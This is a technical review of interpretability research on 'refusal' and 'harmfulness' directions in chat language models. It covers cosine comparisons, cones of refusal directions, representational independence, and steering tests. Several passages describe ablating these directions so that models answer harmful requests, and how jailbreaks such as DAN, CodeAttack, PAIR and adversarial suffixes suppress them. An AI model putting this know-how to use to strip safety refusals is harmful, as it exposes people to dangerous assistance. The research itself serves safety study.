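The most striking result is in the first row, where the standard refusal direction has a cosine of only 0.10 (standard deviation 0.07) with the direction between harmless requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Both vectors subtract the same group, which usually raises the cosine, so this overlap cannot explain the low value.

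Noise does not explain the low cosine of 0.10 either. Directions from separate samples had an average cosine of 0.92 with each other for the standard contrast and 0.77 for the harmless one. Dividing 0.10 by $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.77}$ to correct for noise gives 0.12, and averaging the directions before comparing them gave the same value.

If the standard refusal direction were the sum of a harmfulness vector $a$ and a refusal vector $b$ at right angles, its cosine of 0.10 with $b$ would mean that $a$ is about ten times as long as $b$. The standard refusal direction would then, oddly, be 99% harmfulness by squared length.

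But the other cosines show that the effects of harmfulness and refusal do not simply add. If they did, subtracting answered requests from refused ones would give the same vector $b$ for both harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between the two differences is only 0.28 in the large pool, or about 0.3 after correcting for noise. In Gemma-2-9B, then, the difference between refused and answered requests depends on whether the requests are harmful.

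Part of the reason may be that the harmful requests a model refuses are probably more blatant than those it answers, so comparing the two groups also picks up differences in apparent harm. A model may also refuse some harmless requests because they sound dangerous and others because it cannot do what they ask, so averaging these refusals would mix different signals.

Results on XSTest support this explanation. Its harmless prompts sound dangerous, so refusals of them are probably mistakes about safety. The researchers built a direction from 23 such refusals and a sample of answered harmless prompts. It had a cosine of 0.53 with the standard direction from the large pool, but only 0.15 with the direction from that pool's refused harmless prompts. So the XSTest refusals look more like refusals of harmful requests than like the pool's refusals of harmless ones. With only 23 refusals, this result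 is suggestive at best.

The study's comparison of 11 refusal types supports the same conclusion. Most of the types share a pool of harmless prompts and differ only in the requests that the model should not simply answer. The standard safety direction had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.73 with directions from other safety-related sets, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The similarities were only 0.13 to 0.31 with directions from requests that a model declines for reasons unrelated to danger, because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person.

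### What the names refer to

The standard "refusal direction" therefore seems to represent refusal on grounds of real or apparent danger. The name reasonably describes what the vector does, since adding or removing it controls refusal. But it is too broad for what the vector represents, because other kinds of refusal have different directions. It also doesn't reflect the harmfulness included in the contrast used to compute the vector.

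Other names in this literature can mislead in similar ways:

- Zhao and colleagues' "harmfulness" and "refusal" directions use the same groups of prompts, and the names reflect what the researchers believe each token encodes.
- Llorente-Saguer refers to the last-token vector as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. But Llorente-Saguer selected it for detecting harm, not for controlling refusal.
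- *There Is More to Refusal* describes one of its 11 directions as over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless prompts. It subtracts XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, so it is another harmful-minus-harmless direction. This probably explains its cosine of 0.63 with the standard safety direction, which would otherwise conflict with the 0.10 for refused harmless prompts.

It would be clearer to name each direction by its contrast and token, such as "refused minus answered, harmless requests, last prompt token". These names are clumsy, but they would let readers tell whether two papers' results conflict or come from different vectors.

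### Is harmfulness one direction?

Requests can be harmful in many ways, so Zhao and colleagues built separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in a dataset called CatQA. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with those for the other categories, while the corresponding average for the refusal direction was 0.89. Refusal directions were also generally more alike across categories than harmfulness directions in the other categories and models, although the harmfulness directions in Llama 2 were more alike than those in Qwen2 and Llama 3.

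Two directions with a cosine of 0.60 still have a lot in common. If many category directions had this cosine with each other, each would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.60}$, or 0.77, with their average. A general harmfulness direction would then capture a substantial part of every category but miss much of what is specific to each.

The effect of steering can depend on which harmfulness direction is used. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2 whether prompts about hate, harassment and violence could cause harm, while steering it away from harmfulness. The model always answered "No" when they used the direction for that category or the one for adult content. It did so for only 52% of prompts with the average direction and 32% with the one for political campaigning.

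It is less clear whether anything specific to refusal makes it more uniform than harmfulness. Reblitz-Richardson found only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions at the decision token, but more than 33 at tokens within the text in OLMo, Qwen and Llama, so chance cosines are larger at the decision token. Zhao and colleagues took their refusal directions from the end of the prompt and their harmfulness directions from the end of the instruction, so comparing 0.89 with 0.60 would require a separate chance baseline for each token. Still, *There Is More to Refusal* also found high cosines at the end of the prompt, from 0.73 to 0.92 among four harm-related categories in Gemma-2-9B.

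Detection also becomes less reliable when the type of harm changes. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a request's activations with average harmful and harmless activations across layers. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of sexual content. After the researchers added a few harmful examples from the same domain (50 for sexual content), it caught 94.1%. The Llama 2 version caught 82.3% without any added examples, and the researchers suggest that its more similar harmfulness directions help it generalise.

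But that advantage could come from flagging too many prompts. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user conversations, the Llama 2 detector passed only 35.3% of safe prompts, compared with 80.1% for Qwen2 and 83.5% for Llama 3. The moderation results cover only unsafe categories, so they do not show how many false alarms the added examples caused.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction under each method of extraction. When Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means from max-pooled activations and fitted a new detector, average AUC in the four chat models fell to 0.598, with two models near chance. The same procedure at the last prompt token left an average AUC of 0.780.

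However, the drop is nearly guaranteed no matter how many kinds of harm the model represents, because removing the difference in means makes the two class averages identical on the training prompts. A linear detector then has no difference in averages to use. Suppose half of the harmful prompts involved violence and moved activations by (1, 0), while the other half involved fraud and moved them by (0, 1). The difference in means would be (0.5, 0.5). Removing that direction would put violence at (0.5, −0.5) and fraud at (−0.5, 0.5), on opposite sides of the harmless prompts at the origin. No linear detector could then separate harmful from harmless prompts well, even though the model represented harm along two directions.

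Removing a direction extracted in a different way is more informative. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from max-pooled activations at the same layer, the AUC of a refitted detector changed by at most 0.02. Removing it from last-token activations lowered AUC by 0.19 to 0.40. So the direction that best summarises harm at the end of the prompt is largely unnecessary for detecting harm across the whole request. This is further evidence that a model has no single harmfulness direction that every method finds.

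### Does the refusal direction track danger or register?

Someone on an online forum argued that the refusal direction tracks a request's tone and style rather than how dangerous it is. This is plausible because the standard harmful and harmless prompts differ in style as well as content. AdvBench consists of blunt commands to do something bad, while Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions. As we saw earlier, punctuation alone could separate the two.

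Register is probably not the main explanation for detection. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation, fitted max-pooled directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, and tested them on other datasets. Averaged over 12 models, the directions separated harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding ones with an AUC of 0.979 when the harmful prompts came from HarmBench and 0.975 when they came from JailbreakBench. A detector that responded only to dangerous-sounding words should have done much worse, but these directions could still have picked up other differences in style between the datasets.

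Reblitz-Richardson's paired requests control for style more closely. The requests in each pair have nearly the same form but express opposite intentions, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to handle it honestly. In GPT-OSS-20B, harmful and harmless requests differed on average by about five standard deviations along the harmfulness direction. Differences in tone are very unlikely to explain this gap, but individual words such as "embezzle" might.

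These tests concern the harmfulness direction, but the forum argument is about refusal. The closest test of the refusal direction is in *There Is More to Refusal*, which compares the standard direction with one built from XSTest. XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts are superficially similar, so its direction should contain much less register than the standard one. If the standard direction were mostly register, the cosine between the two should be low, but it averaged 0.70, which means they share about half their squared length. The other half could include register, but also differences in topic between the two sets of prompts.

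Dangerous-sounding wording seems to affect the refusal direction, though. The difference between harmless XSTest prompts that Gemma-2-9B refused and those it answered lay partly along the standard direction (the cosine of 0.53 given above). Zhao and colleagues' models represented such prompts as harmless at the end of the instruction, but by the end of the prompt the representations resembled those of refused harmful requests. So a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, perhaps because of a word like "strangle".

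Wording probably affects refusals more in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests with similar wording but increasingly harmful intent, from setting a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of a crime. OLMo-3-7B refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, while Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten harmful requests in a similar test. Register or alarming vocabulary may therefore explain a good deal of OLMo's refusals, but it doesn't explain Llama's well.

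## Does a right angle mean that two directions act independently?

Most published angles between harmfulness and refusal directions are large, which might suggest that the two directions act independently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* states the usual rule that two features can be changed independently only if their directions are perpendicular. Some researchers make directions perpendicular on purpose. For example, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests a steering direction after removing its component along another, to try to reduce interference between the two.

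If two directions are at a right angle, ablating one leaves the reading along the other unchanged at that layer. But a right angle doesn't guarantee the other requirements of full independence, which are that the readings are unrelated across prompts, that later layers keep the directions separate, and that neither direction changes the effect of the other.

### Perpendicular directions can carry the same information

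If every activation has the form $(t, t)$, like the houses along the diagonal road in the earlier example, the readings along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both $t$. Ablating (1, 0) turns the activation into $(0, t)$, so the number removed from the first entry is still in the second.

More generally, if activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the readings along two vectors $w$ and $c$ have covariance

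$$\mathrm{Cov}(w^{\top}h,\; c^{\top}h) = w^{\top}\Sigma c$$

whereas the angle depends on $w^{\top}c$. In the earlier example of Fisher's discriminant, the two entries had variances of 4 and 0.25. With those variances, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have readings with a correlation of 0.88. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −16) are 131 degrees apart, yet their readings are uncorrelated.

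Even uncorrelated readings can be dependent, as in the sphere example from *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a reading of 0.8 along one axis means that the reading along a perpendicular axis must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. The paper also proves that in three or more dimensions, readings can be independent without a right angle. The proof gives each activation a component of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ at random along one vector, then chooses the rest of the activation so that the reading along a second, non-perpendicular vector doesn't depend on the sign.

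The sphere example has little practical importance, because in 4,096 dimensions a reading of twice the typical size would lower the expected square of a perpendicular reading by less than 0.1%. Correlation is a more serious problem for harm and refusal. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a reading along either direction will usually help predict the reading along the other, whatever the angle between them.

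### Later layers can mix perpendicular directions

Suppose a layer adds the second entry of an activation to the first, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(x + y, y)$. A push along (1, 0) comes out unchanged, but a push along (0, 1) comes out as (1, 1). The layer has reduced the angle between the two pushes from 90 degrees to 45.

The layer turns the activation (2, 3) into (5, 3). If we ablate (0, 1) before the layer, the activation becomes (2, 0) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the reading along (1, 0) is 2 instead of 5. If we ablate (1, 0) instead, the layer outputs (3, 3), and the reading along (0, 1) is still 3. So (0, 1) influences the reading along (1, 0), but not the reverse. An angle cannot represent this asymmetry, because the angle between two vectors is the same in either order.

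Features can also be independent without being perpendicular. In the earlier example of overlapping features, harm lay along (1, 0) and medicine along (0.8, 0.6), 37 degrees apart. A later layer that reads the second entry gets 0.6 times the amount of medicine, however much harm is added. Whether adding one feature changes a later layer's reading of another depends on the angle between the added vector and the vector that layer uses to read the other feature. We can't work out that angle from the angle between the two steering vectors.

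### One direction can change the effect of another

Even if two readings never influence each other, a later unit may combine them. Many units in a neural network respond only above a threshold. For example, if a unit computes $\max(0, x + y - 1.5)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases its output from 0 to 0.5 when $y$ is 1, but has no effect when $y$ is 0.

Backup mechanisms produce the opposite pattern. If the output is $\min(1, x + y)$ and $x$ and $y$ are both 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated one direction at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

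Refusal seems to have backups of this kind across layers. An online forum post reports repeating the 2024 refusal experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ablating each layer's own difference in means. By a keyword count, the model stopped refusing 97 of 100 harmful requests. Layer 12's direction had the largest effect on its own, but ablating at that layer added nothing once the others were ablated, since leaving it out gave 98.

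### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a right angle implies independence, using refusal in seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found a refusal direction by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. They adjusted a random vector until it met three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

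They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ as its edges is the set

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

without the zero vector. The coefficients cannot be negative, because a vector pointing the opposite way would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. The researchers trained the edges and random directions between them to meet the same goals, then tested 256 directions from each cone.

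They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model. The least effective directions in a cone became markedly worse as the number of dimensions increased, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions.

Every direction in a cone like this controls refusal, and two of them can be at any angle from 0 to 90 degrees. So the angle between two directions doesn't show whether they affect the same behaviour. Different directions do seem to work on somewhat different requests, though. For each request, the researchers tried several directions from Gemma's four-dimensional cone and kept the one that worked best. With only a few tries, this succeeded more often than sampling the same number of replies with a single direction.

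### Ablating one of two perpendicular directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular directions act independently by training a refusal direction $r$ at a right angle to the difference in means, $v$. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model and measured the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer. They then ablated one direction and measured the cosine with the other again.

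In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers, even though the two were exactly perpendicular. The map from $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, y)$ produces similar mixing, except that in Gemma the influence ran both ways.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and let $\tilde x^{(l)}_{v}$ be the activation when one ablates $v$ at every layer up to and including $l$. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

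$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{r}, v)$$

For two directions to be independent, ablating one must not change how strongly the activations point along the other. This definition covers both linear and nonlinear effects because it compares activations from actual runs of the model.

Even two perpendicular directions at a single layer are usually not independent in the strict sense, because ablating $v$ shortens the activation and so slightly raises its cosine with $r$. If the activation had a cosine of 0.2 with $v$, its cosine with $r$ would rise by about 2%. In practice, the researchers looked for approximate independence by adding to the training objectives a penalty for squared changes in the cosines. They applied this penalty to harmful requests over only the first 90% of layers, because applying it closer to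 the output constrained the model's replies too much. The directions could therefore still interact in the last few layers.

### What the independent directions did

The search found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first direction barely changed the cosine between the model's activations and the difference in means, and the reverse was also true. Ablating any one of the directions stopped refusals significantly more often than ablating random vectors did. Directions found later had smaller effects, either because the added constraints made the search harder or because the model has only a few such directions.

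Ablating several independent directions together worked better than ablating one. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate of harmful answers rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not bring this improvement. The researchers also found that adding text to a request could suppress one of the independent directions, and that the model then answered about as often as when they ablated it.

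Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The combined ablations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a single mechanism that adds up several readings would behave the same way. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of its readings along four directions, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, exceeds 2.5, and a typical harmful request has a reading of 1 along each. Ablating one direction lowers the sum from 4 to 3, so the model still refuses. Ablating two lowers it to 2, and the model answers. If the readings varied between requests, each additional ablation would make the model answer more requests. The four directions would be representationally independent, yet the effect of ablating one would depend on whether the others had also been ablated.

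The training targets are another reason for caution. The researchers produced the example answers and refusals by ablating or adding the difference in means, then trained every new direction on them. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms they find can be. They do firmly establish that directions at right angles can still interact, and that more than one direction can control refusal.

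*Minionese* (2026), a later study, uses a similar name, "cross-lingual representational independence", for a test that is statistical rather than causal. It fits refusal cones to activations in several languages, without intervening on the model, and correlates how well two directions separate harmful from harmless requests in each language. It found cross-lingual refusal "effectively one-dimensional", since the secondary directions separated requests poorly or even backwards outside English. This casts some doubt on how general the extra dimensions are, but a direction that separates requests poorly might still control refusal, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

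### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that make a model write code

A more extreme example comes from an experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, also described on an online forum. The experimenter started with a vector that made the model reply with Python code when added at layer 8. They then trained a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to produce the same activations at layer 16, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Most of the first 800 or so vectors made the model write code, usually in Python.

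The new vectors had to be much longer than the original, about 20 units compared with 7. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working. One explanation is that each vector has a small component along a single "true" code direction. The squared cosines between mutually perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction cannot add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors could each have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035, with the code direction. At length 20, each would push the activation 0.7 units along that direction. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to push it as far, which is plausible for a vector that nobody had optimised for code.

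But the push along the code direction cannot be the whole explanation. The average of 20 such vectors pushes just as far along that direction as a typical individual vector does, yet it produced an ordinary refusal. It produced code only after the experimenter scaled it back up. The model's response must therefore depend on more than one linear component, and the vectors may work partly by pushing activations far outside their normal range.

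The experiment shows that hundreds of perpendicular vectors can have nearly the same effect. However, it covers one small model, and nobody tested whether ablating one of the vectors changes the reading along another.

Such vectors are rare, however, and finding them took an optimiser. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 617 questions from TruthfulQA, using a learned direction for whether an answer is correct. Perpendicular control directions changed the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points and random ones by 0.8, while learned directions raised it by 2.8 to 10 points across six models. Most perpendicular vectors apparently do very little. So a vector at a right angle to the refusal direction could have the same effect, a different effect or no effect.

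### Two directions at 75 degrees with different effects

Directions can also have largely separate effects without being perpendicular. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and another to separate questions about the model from the same ordinary questions. At layer 20, the classifiers' directions had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

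They then used a sparse autoencoder to remove the 250 features most associated with each category, instead of ablating the directions themselves.

| Features removed at layer 20 | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |

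Removing the features linked to one kind of refusal mostly affected that kind, while removing random features changed nothing. This appears to be strong evidence that the two kinds of refusal depend on different features.

The result for self-reference is weaker than it appears in the table, because the refusal count depended on wording. A language model also rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the self-reference features raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20, with an interval that included zero, and most of the lost refusals had become polite deflections.

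The separation also depended on the layer. At layer 31, removing the harm features raised compliance by 0.75 points on harmful requests and 0.65 points on questions about the model. No one could have predicted this from an angle measured at layer 20.

The two kinds of refusal were not fully independent at layer 20 either. When Khindkar and Povarova added the difference in means for harm on questions about the model, the model still refused but gave different reasons. Words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, whereas adding random directions produced rates between 1.13 and 2.16. In the reverse test, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens in refusals of harmful requests. So intervening on one kind of refusal left the decision about the other mostly intact but changed how the model expressed it, and harm had the larger influence.

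The angle is not very reliable. With only 10 prompts per category and 3,584 dimensions, many different directions separate the training prompts perfectly. Two estimates of the harm direction from the same contrast, the classifier's and the difference in means, were 47 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.68). The removal experiments used at most 20 prompts per category, all in one model, so the percentages are rough too.

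### Should separate concepts be perpendicular?

There is a theoretical case for treating right angles as evidence of independence. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model of language in which every word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or not. A context reveals some of these concepts and leaves others open. The language model assigns a vector $f(d)$ to each context $d$ and a vector $g(c)$ to each word $c$, and predicts words from the dot products $f(d) \cdot g(c)$.

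Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be two words that differ only in concept $i$. Their relative odds depend on the difference between their vectors:

$$\log\frac{p(c_1 \mid d)}{p(c_0 \mid d)} = f(d)^{\top}\left[g(c_1) - g(c_0)\right]$$

Now suppose the context changes to reveal another concept, $j$, and the odds stay the same. The dot product must also stay the same, so the change in $f(d)$ is perpendicular to the direction for concept $i$. If the context direction for $j$ also matches the word direction for $j$, the word directions for the two concepts are perpendicular.

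The theorem states this for concepts that are separated in the graph of dependencies between them. It needs strong conditions:

- Every combination of concepts has a word and a positive probability.
- Training covers every word and context.
- The model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly.
- For the last step, the context and word directions match.

Jiang and colleagues note that these conditions can fail in real language models. The theorem is also limited to the vectors a model uses to choose its next word. Like Park and colleagues' scale, it doesn't cover middle-layer activations.

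The experiments partly support the theory. In simulations with three to seven concepts, context and word directions for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2-7B, the word directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, but context and word directions for the same concept matched much less closely than in the simulations.

However, the derivation above doesn't seem to require the concepts to be separate. Suppose two concepts agree 80% of the time, with probabilities of 0.4 each for (1, 1) and (0, 0), and 0.1 each for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Before the context reveals anything, the odds of (1, 1) against (0, 1) are 4 to 1. If the context reveals that the second concept is 1, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, so the odds are still 4 to 1. The same argument then gives a right angle for two strongly correlated concepts.

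The simulations fit this theory. Given enough dimensions, the directions came out nearly perpendicular whether or not the concepts depended on each other. So on this theory, a right angle suggests that two vectors represent different concepts, but it's poor evidence that the concepts are unrelated. A large cosine would be more informative, because the theory doesn't predict large cosines between different concepts.

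*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that near-right angles between feature directions also limit how much intervening on one feature distorts the model's output. But its explicit bound assumes that features are active at random and that their values are independent, so it cannot establish statistical independence. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular to each other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which three independent concepts must share two dimensions and changing one inevitably affects others.

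### What an angle licenses

Suppose $r$ and $v$ are unit vectors at the same layer with cosine $c$. Ablating $v$ changes the reading along $r$ by exactly $-c$ times the reading along $v$, and adding $\alpha v$ changes the reading along $r$ by $\alpha c$. We cannot conclude anything from the angle about later layers, other prompts or the model's reply.

One can test whether the readings stay separate by ablating each direction in turn and tracking the reading along the other through all the later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Tracking the projection as well as the cosine helps, since the cosine also changes with the length of the activation. Random edits of the same size would show how much change to expect from any disturbance.

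Testing whether the effects are separate requires four runs, with neither direction ablated, with each ablated alone and with both ablated. If $y$ is the model's tendency to refuse, the interaction is

$$I = y_{rv} - y_r - y_v + y_0$$

where the subscripts show which directions were ablated and $y_0$ is the normal run. If the effects simply add, $I$ is zero. In the earlier example of a backup mechanism, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1, or −1. The best measure of $y$ is probably the log-odds of a refusal, because a refusal rate near 0 or 100% can hide large changes inside the model.

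Ablation can also put a model into states it would never reach on its own. Interchange patching reduces this risk by replacing one prompt's value along the direction with the value from a matched prompt, leaving everything else at that layer unchanged. *The Confidence Manifold* uses a version that learns which dimensions to swap between correctly and incorrectly answered questions. In five models, swapping one to five dimensions worked best. Steering alone can show that a direction matters, but not how many others also matter.

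*Parasite Features* (2026) applies a causal standard to pairs of detection and steering directions. It treats a pair as independent if the two directions concern unrelated features of the training data and moving along the detection direction doesn't shift the decision boundary that the steering direction sets. It reports that such pairs exist in pretrained models. It notes that two directions may influence each other while other parts of the model cancel that influence in normal use, so an experiment that disables those parts could reveal a dependence that ordinary prompts never show.

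The decisive test of whether the harmfulness and refusal directions act independently is to intervene on each one separately and record both whether the model refuses and whether it still classifies the request as harmful.

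## Do the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects?

Zhao and colleagues tested the harmfulness and refusal directions separately in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests. But when the researchers asked Qwen2 and Llama 3 whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer, while the refusal direction mostly had no effect.

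The two directions have different effects, but they are not causally independent, because raising harmfulness also raises refusal. The evidence is weaker than it looks, since the researchers added the two vectors at different tokens and a later replication succeeded on only one of two models.

### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

The argument starts from the result described earlier, that activations cluster by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the last token of the prompt.

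To measure this for individual requests, Zhao and colleagues averaged the earlier score $s$, which compares an activation with two reference averages, over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^{l}\!\left(h^{l}_{\text{inst}}\right), \qquad \Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^{l}\!\left(h^{l}_{\text{post}}\right)$$

The harmfulness score uses the last instruction token, and the refusal score uses the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together across harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They diverged when the model refused harmless requests, which had negative harmfulness scores, or answered harmful ones, many of which had positive harmfulness scores.

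Jailbreaks can also affect the two scores differently. Yu and colleagues had concluded that jailbreaks work by making harmful requests look benign to the model, but Zhao and colleagues found that this is true of only some jailbreaks. Requests reworded with persuasive arguments sometimes had negative harmfulness scores. Adversarial suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases left the harmfulness score high.

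*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar variety in Llama-3.1-8B, based on layer 27 readings for three kinds of successful attack. DAN, which gives the model a persona, lowered the refusal reading but not the harmfulness reading. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. PAIR, which rewords the request, lowered the harmfulness reading while the refusal reading stayed active.

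The PAIR result doesn't fit well with the explanation Chua and colleagues prefer, that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing these directions before a refusal can start. The PAIR attacks succeeded even though the refusal direction was active at this layer, so its activity there is not enough to make the model refuse.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) extends the comparison to attacks spread over a conversation. Directions from the end of the instruction detected harm more consistently than directions from later tokens, and the two had low cosine similarity. The paper describes harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct". But its later-token directions were computed by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, so they may only partly reflect refusal.

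All of these results come from reading activations. They show that harm and refusal can diverge, but not how either direction affects the model.

### Both directions can cause refusals

Zhao and colleagues next added each direction to the activations of harmless requests, one layer at a time. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 (94% of requests), and the refusal direction did so at layer 11 (100%). On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, even at its most effective layer.

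The researchers suggest that models use the harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal is sometimes not enough on its own. This is plausible, but a difference in vector length could produce the same pattern. They added each difference in means without rescaling it, so the two vectors may have had different lengths. A shorter harmfulness vector would cause fewer refusals even if its direction were just as effective.

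The close agreement on Llama 3 is also hard to interpret, because rates of 94% and 100% are both close to the ceiling, where differences between directions disappear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured refusals at several steering strengths for each of its 11 directions. At moderate strengths, directions related to safety needed less steering to cause refusals than those related to the model's abilities. At high strengths, the directions had nearly identical effects.

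The choice of layer also matters. Chua and colleagues re-extracted the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that their cosine similarity peaks around layer 12 and is lower in layers 20 to 28. If Llama 3 is similar, Zhao and colleagues got their best results near the layer where the two directions overlap most. Part of the 94% could then come from a refusal component in the harmfulness direction, without any change in how the model represents the request's harmfulness.

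Removing a harm direction reduces refusal. Mohammad and Bayazıt ablated their harm direction at a single layer, typically between 14 and 18, on 200 jailbreak prompts that a model would normally refuse. The refusal rate fell from about 94% to about 60%, and the replies stayed coherent. This fits the idea that refusal depends on harmfulness. However, their direction comes from the last token, where refusal tends to dominate in a chat prompt, so the ablation may have removed some refusal directly.

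### Asking the model whether the request is harmful

Counting refusals can't show whether a vector made the model judge a request harmful or just made it refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" task in which these two effects lead to opposite answers.

For example, the researchers place the request "how to kill the lights in my room?" in a template stating that the user wants to do this. They then ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model should answer "No".

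If adding a vector makes the model judge the request harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly", which is the correct answer for a harmful request. If the vector only pushes the model towards refusing, the answer should stay "No", because "No" typically begins a refusal and "Certainly" usually begins a helpful reply.

The task also tests whether the two vectors differ in more than strength. Suppose both vectors only raised the same internal quantity, and more of it always made refusal more likely. Both vectors would then push the answer to the harm question the same way. If they push it in opposite ways, they can't both be acting through that one quantity.

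The results on Qwen2 were as follows:

| Request | Intervention | Correct answer | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | "No" | Flips towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | Flips towards "No" |
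| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | "Certainly" | Stays "Certainly" |

The pattern was similar with two other wordings of the question, and with another wording on Llama 3.

The second row proves little by itself, because a vector that did nothing would also leave the answer at "No". The third row is more informative, because subtracting the refusal direction made Qwen2 more likely to say that a harmless request could cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it should not make a harmless request seem harmful. The result makes sense if the direction mainly shifts the model between words used to refuse a request and words used to accept it.

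The same result raises a doubt about what "refusal" means here. A commenter on an online forum pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a model that truly refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to promote words the model has learned to refuse with. On this view, the task separates harmfulness from a fairly shallow tendency to produce refusal words, but it doesn't show whether the model also represents deciding not to help.

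### Different but not independent

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models reason about harm "independently from their refusal behaviors". Their results only partly support this. Steering along the refusal direction mostly leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but steering along the harmfulness direction changes both that judgment and the refusal rate.

The earlier example of a layer that turns $(x, y)$ into $(x + y, y)$ has the same one-way influence, with refusal as $x$ and harmfulness as $y$.

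If the two directions were causally independent, adding the harmfulness direction would not affect refusal. On Llama 3, adding it made the model refuse almost every harmless request. The size of this effect is uncertain because the vectors may overlap, but the directions are independent only if that overlap explains the entire effect.

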